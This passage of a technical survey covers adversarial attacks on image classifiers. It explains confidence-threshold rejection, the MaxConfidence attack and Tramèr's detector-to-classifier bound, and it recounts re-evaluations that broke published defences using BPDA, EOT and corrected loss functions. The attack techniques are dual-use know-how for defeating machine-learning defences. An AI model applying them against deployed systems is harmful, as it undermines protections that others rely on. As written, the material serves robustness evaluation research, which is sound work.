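| Wrong when clean, always rejected | 1 | 1 | left out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result | 10 | 7/10 | 2/9 | 3/10 | 7/10 | 6.8/10 |

The nine in 2/9 doesn't show how many inputs the model never answers. In an extreme case, a model could classify only five of ten clean images correctly, always reject the other five, and resist every attack on the five it answers. Its TPR would be 100% and its thresholded robust error would be 0/5, a perfect score for a model that never answers half its inputs. Its robust error with detection would be 5/10. The 99% rule cannot prevent this, because it limits rejections only among images that the model classifies correctly. Papers that report thresholded robust error should therefore also report the rejection rate over all clean images.

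Dividing by all ten inputs avoids that problem but counts wrong answers and refusals together. The three errors in 3/10 are two wrong answers that a user would act on and one refusal. A model that an attacker can never fool but that rejects three clean images in ten would also score 3/10, and a hospital might find that model tolerable. The 3/10 also leaves out the four inputs that an attacker can make the model reject with a tiny change. At α = 0.05 the error includes those four and rises to 7/10, but a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the model gives seven wrong answers or two.

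## What theory says about attacking and detecting under a confidence threshold

All the measures in the previous section count an accepted mistake, meaning a wrong answer with a confidence of at least τ, as an error. To measure any of them, an evaluator needs a search that finds accepted mistakes where they exist. The usual PGD attack instead searches for an altered image on which the true class has a low probability. With three or more classes, the two searches can end at different images.

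### Maximising confidence in a wrong class

The attacker needs only one version of an image: the permitted version that the model misclassifies with the highest confidence. If that confidence is at least τ, this version is an accepted mistake. Otherwise, every other misclassified version is also below τ, and no accepted mistake exists. The choice of version does not depend on τ, so a search that always found it would be optimal for every threshold, and the attacker would not need to know the defender's threshold.

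Stutz and colleagues turn this into an objective for PGD by maximising the probability of any class other than the true one:

$$m(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \max_{k\ne y}\ f_k(x+\delta).$$

For thresholds above one half, an accepted mistake exists exactly when $m(x)\ge\tau$, because a class with more than half of the probability must be the top class. Below one half, the equivalence fails. Suppose that τ = 0.35, class 1 is the true class, and the permitted versions include one with probabilities (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and one with (0.30, 0.40, 0.30). The objective is higher for the first, where a wrong class reaches 0.45, but the model still classifies that version correctly, so only the second is an accepted mistake.

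Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, therefore claims only that the attacker of a single image need not know the threshold if it is at least one half. CCAT's threshold on SVHN, about 0.6, meets this condition. But a model whose correct answers often have low confidence can have a 99% TPR threshold below one half. In that case, an evaluator should keep the most confident misclassified image found during the search, even if a correctly classified image has a higher probability for a wrong class.

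Cross-entropy loss can misdirect an attacker's search at any confidence threshold. Suppose class 1 is the true class and the attacker can reach two versions of an image, A and B.

| Version | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Cross-entropy loss | Outcome at τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 3.91 | rejected |
| B | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 1.39 | accepted and wrong |

A perfect cross-entropy attack returns A, which the model rejects, so the evaluator concludes that the defence held. An attack that maximises confidence returns B and breaks the defence.

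The gradients show how this happens. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. At A, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the three scores is (−0.98, +0.49, +0.49). An attack that follows it lowers the true class's score and raises the scores of both wrong classes equally, so neither becomes more probable than the other. The gradient of the log probability of class 2 is (−0.02, +0.51, −0.49). An attack that follows this gradient barely changes the true class's score, because that class already has almost no probability, and instead moves probability from class 3 to class 2.

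More generally, if the true class has probability *p* and there are *K* classes, the most probable wrong class has a probability between (1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1) and 1 − *p*. With ten classes and *p* = 0, the range is 0.11 to 1. A low *p* is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a confident mistake. With two classes, both limits equal 1 − *p*, so the two objectives agree. The difference between the objectives matters most for a defence like CCAT, whose training spreads probability evenly over the classes on altered images, making outcomes like A more likely.

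### MaxConfidence and success-failure curves

Ian Goodfellow, Yao Qin and David Berthelot built an evaluation method on this argument in *Evaluation Methodology for Attacks against Confidence Thresholding Models*, submitted to the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations. Their MaxConfidence attack runs an existing targeted attack once for each wrong class and keeps the result with the highest confidence. The *attacks module* documentation for CleverHans, a software library of attacks, describes the result as optimal for every threshold above 0.5, provided the underlying optimiser is optimal.

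That is a demanding condition for deep networks. Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proved optimality in several theoretical settings, but they considered only one of them realistic, which was attacks on linear models. In a linear model, each class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The log probability of a chosen target class is then a concave function of the image, so it has no local peaks lower than the highest one. The permitted region under an L∞ or L2 limit is convex, so gradient steps of a suitable size lead to the best point from any start. For a model with ten classes, nine such searches, one for each wrong class, find the true maximum. The usual cross-entropy attack has no such guarantee with three or more classes, even on a linear model, because it minimises a concave function, which can have several separate low points at the edges of the region.

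They also proposed reporting a curve instead of a single error rate. The success rate at a threshold is the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly and accepts. The failure rate is the share of inputs for which the attacker gets a wrong answer accepted. Five made-up inputs show how the curve is built.

| Input | Confidence in the right answer, clean image | Highest confidence in a wrong class under attack |
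|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

At τ = 0.6, the model succeeds on all five clean images and fails on four under attack. Raising τ to 0.8 lowers the success rate to 4/5 and the failure rate to 2/5. At 0.9 the rates are 3/5 and 1/5, and at 0.96 they are 2/5 and zero. The success-failure curve plots these pairs with failure on the horizontal axis and success on the vertical, so a good defence has a curve close to the upper left corner. One attack per input is enough for all thresholds above one half, because the evaluator can compare the same values in the last column with each threshold.

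Unlike the ROC curve, this curve accounts for the model's mistakes on clean images, which lower the success rate. Robust error with detection counts an input if it is a failure or is not a success, so it is at most the failure rate plus (1 − the success rate). At τ = 0.8 it is 3/5, because an attacker can fool the model on inputs 1 and 3, and the model rejects the clean version of input 5.

A weak attack makes the whole curve look too good. Goodfellow plotted several curves for one regularised MNIST classifier under an L∞ limit of 0.3. A PGD attack with 40 steps gave a higher curve than one with 1,000 smaller steps. Combining both attacks with random noise lowered the curve slightly further, and adding restarts lowered it again. Goodfellow argues that a paper defending the model should report only the lowest curve.

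Knowing the confidence threshold τ helps when the attacker's search is imperfect. An attacker with a batch of images and limited computing time can stop working on an image once the model gives a wrong answer with confidence above τ, and use the time saved on the other images. A test aimed at one threshold can therefore find more failures at that threshold than a general test can in the same computing time.

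Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot found that simple defences did well on MNIST but not on CIFAR, which they saw as one more reason to retire MNIST as a benchmark for robustness. MNIST is unusually easy to defend because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 undoes most changes of up to 0.3.

### One run per wrong class, or one run over all of them

MaxConfidence runs a separate search for each wrong class, whereas Stutz and colleagues run one search that increases the probability of whichever wrong class is currently most likely. The two methods have the same theoretical optimum, because the order of maximising over images and classes doesn't matter, but they can behave differently in practice because a single search may pursue a class whose probability can't be raised as far as another's. Suppose that class 2 starts with a probability of 0.10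 and class 3 with 0.05, and that within the limit class 2 can reach 0.55 and class 3 can reach 0.90. A single search starts by raising class 2 and may stop at 0.55, which a threshold of 0.6 rejects. A search aimed at class 3 is more likely to find a mistake that the threshold accepts.

This can happen even with a linear model. The function for each class has no local peaks below its maximum, but the maximum of several such functions can have a separate peak for every class. Restarts help because different starting points may lead to different classes, but they do not ensure that the search covers every class.

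A single run takes less computation than a separate search for each wrong class, which requires nine runs for ten classes and 999 for the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Stutz and colleagues also use their attack during training, on half of every batch, where nine runs per image would take a lot of computation. The saving matters much less in a final test on 1,000 images with ten classes. Chen and colleagues target each wrong class separately when they test their own defence.

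### Rejecting by another score

The optimality argument also holds for scores that are not probabilities. If a system accepts any input with a high enough score, the attacker should look for the misclassified version with the highest score. Maximising the top-class probability may therefore be the wrong objective if the system uses a different score.

Chen and colleagues' defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), does not use a confidence threshold. It runs a short PGD search around the input *z*, which ends at a nearby image *T*(*z*), and rejects *z* if the model classifies the two differently. An attacker therefore needs the same wrong answer on both. For each wrong class *j*, Chen and colleagues maximise

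$$\log f_j(z)+\log f_j(T(z))$$

and then keep the best result over all classes. They compared this with an attack that only raises the confidence at *z*, and with the standard AutoAttack. Each figure is the robust accuracy with detection that remained when CPR used an adversarially trained network, so lower means a stronger attack.

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 97.6% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
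| High confidence at *z* | 97.8% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| High confidence at *z* and *T*(*z*) | 96.1% | 56.7% | 57.4% |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, nearly all of the improvement over AutoAttack comes from seeking high confidence. On MNIST, seeking high confidence at *z* alone does no better than AutoAttack, and the attack must take the second image into account to improve on it.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) raises the same concern for models that answer questions about images. It tests a gate that uses a model's internal activations to decide whether to accept its answer. At three thresholds, where the gate accepted between 10% and 53% of the wrong answers on clean images, the accuracy of accepted answers fell under attack. In seven or eight of twelve settings, it fell below the accuracy of a system that accepts everything. The drop became small only when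 the gate rejected almost nothing. A user therefore cannot escape this kind of attack by adjusting the threshold, as expected if the attack gives wrong answers high scores.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Detecting an altered image seems easier than classifying it correctly, and Tramèr bounds how much easier it can be. Suppose a model with a reject option, which Tramèr calls a detector, has a robust error with detection of β at distance ε. One can then turn it into a classifier that always answers, with a robust error of at most β at distance ε/2 and an error on clean images no higher than the detector's. The classifier treats an image *z* as follows.

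1. Run the detector on *z*. If it accepts *z*, return its answer.
2. If it rejects *z*, search for an image within ε/2 of *z* that the detector accepts, and return its answer on that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random class.

The new classifier can fail only on inputs where the detector also fails. If the detector is robust on a clean image *x*, it correctly classifies every image within ε of *x* that it accepts. An attacker may move *x* by at most ε/2 to *z*. If the detector accepts *z*, the answer is right. If it rejects *z*, step 2 will find an accepted image within ε/2 of *z*, because *x* is one. The search may return a different image *x′*, but *x′* is within ε/2 of *z* and therefore within ε of *x*, so the detector classifies it correctly too.

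The argument comes from coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The factor of two also has a geometric explanation. Suppose two clean images of different classes are a distance *D* apart. A classifier has to assign the midpoint to one class or the other, so it cannot be robust on both images to perturbations of size *D*/2 or more. A detector can reject everything between the two images, which makes it robust to perturbations of almost size *D*.

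Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier with robust error β at ε/2, one can build a detector whose robust error with detection is at most β at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different answer anywhere within ε/2 of it. If it accepted a wrong answer on an image within ε of *x*, the classifier would have to give that same wrong answer halfway between the two, which is within ε/2 of *x*. (The halfway image always exists under L∞ and L2, but not under L0 if the number of changed pixels is odd.) The detector also rejects every clean image that has a class change within ε/2, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2.

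### Checking fourteen published detectors

The first theorem lets a reader check claims about a detector without running an attack. This is useful because few detectors have survived long enough to serve as a comparison. If a paper reports 90% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, the theorem implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier known to Tramèr in 2022 reached about 79% at that limit without extra training data. Either the paper has made a breakthrough in robust classification without announcing it, or its claim is wrong.

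Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper did not report robust error with detection, he subtracted three error rates from 100%: the model's ordinary error, the share of clean images it rejects and the share of adversarial examples it misses. This can understate the claimed robust accuracy because some inputs may count twice. One CIFAR-10 detector had 5% clean error, rejected up to 20% of clean images and missed up to 19% of attacks within an L2 limit of 4, so its claimed robust accuracy with detection is at least 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56%. The best classifier had 10% robust accuracy at a limit of 2.

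The table gives a selection of the claims.

| Dataset | Limit ε for the detector | Claimed robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
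| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier better than the best one of the time. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which fits most of them, but the margins vary. An improvement from 30% to 75% is hard to believe, while one from 36% to 43% or from 5% to 7% would be more ordinary. The existing classifiers' figures come from attacks, which can miss adversarial examples, so the true gaps may be larger than those in the table.

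Tramèr says the claims were implausible mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Adaptive attacks can also be too weak. One of the papers tested its MNIST detector against an adaptive attack with an L2 limit of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that limit can often replace the image with a genuine one of the wrong class, which no detector can distinguish from a clean input. The paper still claimed a robust accuracy of at least 74%.

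### What the inefficiency leaves open

In step 2, the constructed classifier has to find an accepted image. For a neural network this is a hard optimisation problem, and no known method solves it both quickly and reliably. A detector could therefore be as good as its paper claims without yielding a usable classifier, so the theorem alone does not refute any of the 12 claims.

Tramèr's suspicion also assumes that a lack of computation is not what limits robust classifiers. Some evidence supports this. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty seems to lie in generalising to new images. Earlier researchers also proved that, for an artificial problem with two Gaussian classes, greater robustness requires more training data regardless of the computation available. The reduction adds no data and uses extra computation only when classifying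 an image. However, researchers have constructed other artificial problems where a robust classifier exists but is infeasible to compute. Tramèr gives these little weight for natural images because human vision apparently handles small changes well and efficiently. The assumption seems reasonable, but it is unproven and reflects what researchers knew how to do in 2022.

Certified defences behave as the theory would suggest. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At 8/255 and 16/255 respectively, the figures were 33% and 32%. The classifier and detector differ by at most two points in each pair, which is consistent with the factor of two, and weak attacks cannot have inflated these accuracies because they are proven. Tramèr notes that this support is weaker than it looks, because with unlimited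 computation one could certify any robust classifier by checking every permitted image. It would therefore not be surprising if a better but inefficient certified classifier existed.

The check also cannot confirm that a claim is correct. Stutz and colleagues report a thresholded robust error of 68.4% for CCAT on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.03. Robust error with detection cannot be lower than this, so the claim implies a classifier with at most 31.6% robust accuracy at 0.015, far below the 79% that others had reached at about that distance. Such a modest claim is not suspicious, but the true error could still be higher if the attacks were weak. The check also does not cover every kind of change, because its proof relies on the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches are usually measured by the size of the area an attacker may repaint, and this measure does not satisfy the inequality.

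### Rejecting inputs near the decision boundary

Tramèr's second construction rejects anything within ε/2 of a change of class. Chen and colleagues analyse the same idea with an adjustable distance, which shows what it costs. They start from any two-class classifier *f\** without a reject option and choose a number δ between 0 and 1. The new model, $f_\delta$, rejects an input if it lies within δε of the decision boundary, the surface where *f\** switches from one class to the other. Elsewhere it gives the same answer as *f\**. Their theorem bounds its robust error curve by the ordinary robust error of *f\** at a different distance:

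$$R_\epsilon(f_\delta,\alpha)\ \le\ R_{\epsilon'}(f^*),\qquad \epsilon'=\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon,\ (1-\delta)\epsilon\}.$$

Each term corresponds to one way of failing.

- For an accepted mistake, the attacker must cross the boundary and go at least another δε beyond it. The total change is at most ε, so the clean image lies within (1 − δ)ε of the boundary.
- For a rejection that counts as an error, the attacker moves the image by at most αε and ends up within δε of the boundary. The clean image then lies within (α + δ)ε of it.

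A larger δ makes accepted mistakes harder to produce and rejections easier. The table shows this for δ = 1/4, assuming the boundary is flat and *f\** classifies all clean images correctly.

| Distance from the clean image to the boundary | Worst outcome for *f\** | Worst outcome for $f_\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.25ε | mistake | accepted mistake; the clean image is also rejected |
| 0.25ε to 0.75ε | mistake | accepted mistake |
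| 0.75ε to ε | mistake | rejection, after a change of 0.5ε to 0.75ε |
| ε to 1.25ε | none | rejection, after a change of 0.75ε to ε |
| above 1.25ε | none | none |

Rejection helps in the third row, where it replaces mistakes. It hurts in the first row, where the model rejects unaltered images, and in the fourth, where it rejects images that *f\** would have classified correctly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many images lie in each range and on how harmful a rejection is. In Chen and colleagues' example, every image is at least 0.75ε from the boundary. The error of $f_\delta$ is then zero for all α up to 1/2, while *f\** fails on every image within ε of the boundary. For α of 1 − δ or more, the theorem no longer guarantees any benefit, and $f_\delta$ may do worse than *f\**.

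For a given α, the bound is best when its two terms are equal, at δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. If rejecting an altered image never counts as an error (α = 0), ε′ is ε/2, the same factor of two as in Tramèr's theorem. The advantage of the reject option shrinks linearly as α increases, and disappears at α = 1, where no rejection is allowed and ε′ = ε. Chen and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, meaning that for every α there are simple data distributions on which no selective classifier can beat it.

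A confidence threshold can create a similar rejection zone, but its width depends on how quickly the class probabilities change with the input. Suppose the model classifies a clean image correctly with a confidence of at least τ, where τ is above one half. Every wrong class then has a probability of at most 1 − τ, and an attacker has to raise one of them to τ. If no class probability can change by more than *L* per unit of distance, the attacker has to move the image by at least (2τ − 1)/*L*. With τ = 0.9 and *L* = 20, this distance is 0.04, which would protect the image against attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.03. With *L* = 200, it is only 0.004. A high threshold therefore guarantees little if a tiny change to the image can shift the network's confidence from one class to another.

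CPR is an attempt to put the theorem into practice, including for more than two classes. To stay within their limits on rejecting clean images, Chen and colleagues set the rejection distance to 0.1 on MNIST, where the L∞ perturbation limit was 0.3, and to 0.0055 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where it was 8/255. The resulting values of δ, about 0.33 and 0.18, are well below the 0.5 that would be best at α = 0. The theorem also assumes that the model detects every boundary within the rejection distance, whereas CPR searches for one with 10 or 20 steps of PGD. If the search misses a nearby change of class, CPR accepts an image that $f_\delta$ would reject, and the bound no longer applies.

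## Re-evaluations of defences that must classify every input

Researchers who doubt a published defence can build a new attack and run it on the released model, or on one retrained from the released code, under the original threat model. If the new attack finds far more adversarial examples than the original evaluation did, much of the reported robustness was due to the earlier attack being weak. Most of these studies report robust accuracy, which is lower when the attack is more successful.

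### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences in papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose authors claimed white-box robustness without a proof. One of the nine was a method for detecting altered images. They left out two defences with proofs and one whose authors claimed only black-box robustness. Because they selected defences by rule, their result describes a whole group of papers and not just the ones that looked easy to break.

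Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The seven obfuscated their gradients in three ways.

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, so the derivative is zero.
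- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next. One defence for ImageNet resized every photograph to a random size and padded it at random. A gradient computed for one size and position can be misleading for another.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations. PixelDefend uses a model of what ordinary images look like to move each input towards a more probable image before classifying it. Differentiating through all its steps is like differentiating through an extremely deep network.

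### How the attacks got useful gradients back

The workaround for shattered gradients is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It runs the image through the real filter, takes the classifier's gradient at the result and applies it to the unfiltered image. If a filter *g* changes the current image $\hat{x}$ only slightly before the classifier *f* receives it, the attack can use the approximation

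$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\ \approx\ \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

A filter that rounds pixel values to the nearest tenth, turning 0.43 into 0.4 and 0.46 into 0.5, shows why this works. Its derivative is zero at both values, but over a wider range its output rises as fast as its input, so a derivative of one guides the attack better than the true derivative. If a filter does not resemble the identity function, the attacker looks for another smooth approximation. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each hard jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. They used the approximation only on the backward pass. When they also used it on the forward pass, the attack did not work at all on PixelDefend and was many times weaker on thermometer encoding.

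The remedy for randomness is expectation over transformation (EOT). If the defence applies a random transformation *t*, the attacker maximises the average loss over all the transformations that it might apply. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so it is enough to draw *k* transformations at every step and compute

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\ \approx\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y).$$

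The attacker needs to know the distribution of the randomness but not the values the defence will draw. For a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network, ten draws per step were enough to reduce accuracy to 0%. The original evaluation had used an attack with a single gradient step.

Attackers use reparameterisation when the filter *g* runs a long optimisation loop. They look for a differentiable function *h* whose outputs the filter does not change, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$ for every *z*. They can then search over *z* instead of over images and leave the filter out of the calculation, because $f(g(h(z)))=f(h(z))$.

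The table shows claimed and remaining accuracy for three of the defences, all at an L∞ limit of 0.031.

| Defence | Dataset | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

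Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing, had considered an attack over many more random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. EOT only needs to sample from the choices at each step. The 0% result also does not depend on lucky draws, because Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the model misclassified it ten times out of ten.

In the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, a black-box attack was more effective than the white-box attack, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. Adversarial examples made on a different model reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

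The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST digit with the nearest image that a generative network can produce. Here *h* is the generative network, and Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among its outputs. If the defence searched perfectly for the nearest image, it would have returned these examples unchanged and failed. Its actual search is imperfect and altered them enough to stop the attack from working. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the images. Part of the remaining robustness therefore came from the imperfect search.

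### Thirteen defences with better evaluations

By 2020, nearly all papers proposing defences had responded to this criticism by reporting some kind of adaptive attack. To test whether that had solved the problem, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen defences published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They chose defences that illustrated distinct ideas, and if two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they took only one. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below what the papers had reported. They sent their findings to each defence's authors, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

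Three of the thirteen papers contained no adaptive evaluation, according to the individual case studies, although the abstract describes all thirteen as having attempted one. The study therefore tests evaluation practice around 2019, not only adaptive attacks that fell short.

Eight of the thirteen defences classify every input. The table covers six of these, all of which were tested on CIFAR-10. The L∞ limit was 0.01 for ensemble diversity and about 0.031 for the other five.

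| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack | What changed in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 24% | under 0.5% | Aimed at the target point of a wrong class |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Removed unstable calculations and changed the loss |
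| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Took larger and more numerous steps, and added a different type of attack |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 43.9% | Differentiated through the whole defence |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | Averaged gradients over the defence's randomness |

The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss defence shows that changing an attack's objective can matter more than using a more powerful search. The defence assigns every class a fixed target point and trains a network *g* to map each image close to its class's point. It classifies a new image by the nearest target point. To run standard attacks, the original evaluation treated the negative distances as class scores and applied cross-entropy to them.

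Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest of these scores was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Converting such scores into probabilities gives each wrong class about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. As a test, they divided all the scores by a constant, which cannot change any prediction. Accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 18%, so the scale of the scores had been hindering the search.

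They then dropped the probabilities altogether. With $\mu_i$ as the target point of a wrong class *i*, they minimised

$$\lVert g(x)-\mu_i\rVert_2^2$$

for each wrong class in turn. This objective follows the defence's own decision rule, and its gradient does not disappear when the model is very sure of its answer. Accuracy fell below 0.5%.

The error-correcting defence looked more complicated. It gives each class a codeword made of bits, trains several networks to predict the bits, and picks the class with the closest codeword. An attacker would supposedly have to fool many networks at once. The paper cited its falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. However, it reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. Accuracy should have fallen to chance level at that limit, so the higher figure was evidence that gradients were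 being masked.

The cause was numerical instability in the code that computed the loss. Each network ended in a function that squeezed its output into the range from 0 to 1, and the program then took a logarithm, converted the results into probabilities and took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing function and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with a loss that depends on the gap between the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class. These changes alone brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes five times from different starting points and accepted an adversarial example from any iteration instead of only the last, which brought accuracy below 5%.

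### Consistent objectives and the case against automation

In each of these cases, the successful attack was simpler than the defence. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient descent on the whole defence and making the attack more complex only if that fails. One defence they attacked cleaned MNIST images with a form of Fourier transform, and its authors claimed over 75% accuracy when an attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the cleaning step so that standard software could differentiate it, then ran an existing attack. The attack succeeded by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model.

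They also recommend a consistent objective, one for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. If an objective is inconsistent, even a perfect search may return an image that does not fool the defence, as with cross-entropy against a confidence threshold. The defence in another of the thirteen papers combined three networks by majority vote. Suppose there are two classes and the networks give the wrong one probabilities of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so an attack on the average appears to have succeeded, but two of the three networks still vote for the right class.

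Tramèr and colleagues tried that inconsistent objective anyway, because it was easy, and it reduced the defence's accuracy to 1.5%. They present this as a reminder that their recommendations are not strict rules. A consistent objective removes one reason why an attack may fail, but an attack with an inconsistent objective can still be good enough.

The strongest claim in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* is that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and a technique borrowed from an earlier paper often failed until somebody adjusted it. The ME-Net paper, for instance, used BPDA for its non-differentiable filter but did not average over the filter's random choices. The paper on mixup inference, a defence that blends each input with other images, averaged over several finished adversarial examples, each from an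 attack that had failed by itself. Averaging within each step of the attack works much better because it gives the search a stable direction.

Their thirteen cases establish that a person or a program has to diagnose each defence, which is a narrower claim than the one they make. They deliberately chose defences based on different ideas, so unsurprisingly one fixed attack did not suffice. They also say that every attack used only techniques already in the literature, which leaves open whether a program could diagnose a defence and choose among those techniques.

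### Errors in defences and in attacks

SABRE, a defence that cleans images before classifying them, appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The paper reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke four successive versions of SABRE's code by changing one line each time.

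1. The original evaluation had applied BPDA to a cleaning step that was already differentiable. This replaced a good gradient with a poor one. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.
2. The authors added a rounding step that their paper had not mentioned. They had written it to be differentiable, but its gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. This time BPDA was the right remedy, and accuracy on a CIFAR-10 model that Carlini trained from their code fell to 0%.
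3. The next version rounded its inputs to a few levels inside the cleaning network, which made the gradient zero. Carlini left the rounding out while searching and put it back for the final test. Accuracy fell to 0% again.
4. The last version removed the rounding, and PGD now increased accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4%, less than random guessing would achieve with ten classes.

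The original paper reported two results that were clear signs of a flawed evaluation. Accuracy was about 93% at an L∞ limit of 0.5, and on a speech dataset the model did better under attack than without one. When Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 images of the paper and a checklist for evaluations, its output identified both problems. Reviewers at a leading conference had accepted the paper. SABRE's developers also told Carlini that they had meant it to resist only the attacks they had tested, which is a much weaker claim than readers would assume.

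In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a more careful defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere*. It gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. The combining rule, CrossMax, adjusts the scores, sorts them and takes one of the highest for each class instead of an average. The defence did well against AutoAttack. When an attacker could change an image without limit, the changes looked like the target class, as they do for adversarially trained models, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

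Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the original attack. They retrained the model's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. An effective attack should then always succeed, but this one succeeded only 60% of the time. They then built a stronger attack in stages, each keeping the earlier changes.

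| Attack at an L∞ limit of 8/255 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

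These figures are averages of ten runs on 100 images, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the fall from 62% to 11% is far too large to be chance. The largest single improvement on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax throughout the search. A similar replacement had failed against PixelDefend in 2018. Whether a particular trick helps therefore depends on the defence, which is the best argument for Tramèr and colleagues' view of automation.

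The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each attack's limit from the previous attack's output, so the total change could grow well beyond 8/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the limit, and showed that the defence kept some robustness against attacks that stayed within the limit. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and thanked Fort. They now recommend saving the altered images to disk and checking them with a separate program. A reader can then easily verify the size of each change and the model's answer without trusting the attack code.

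### Purification with diffusion models

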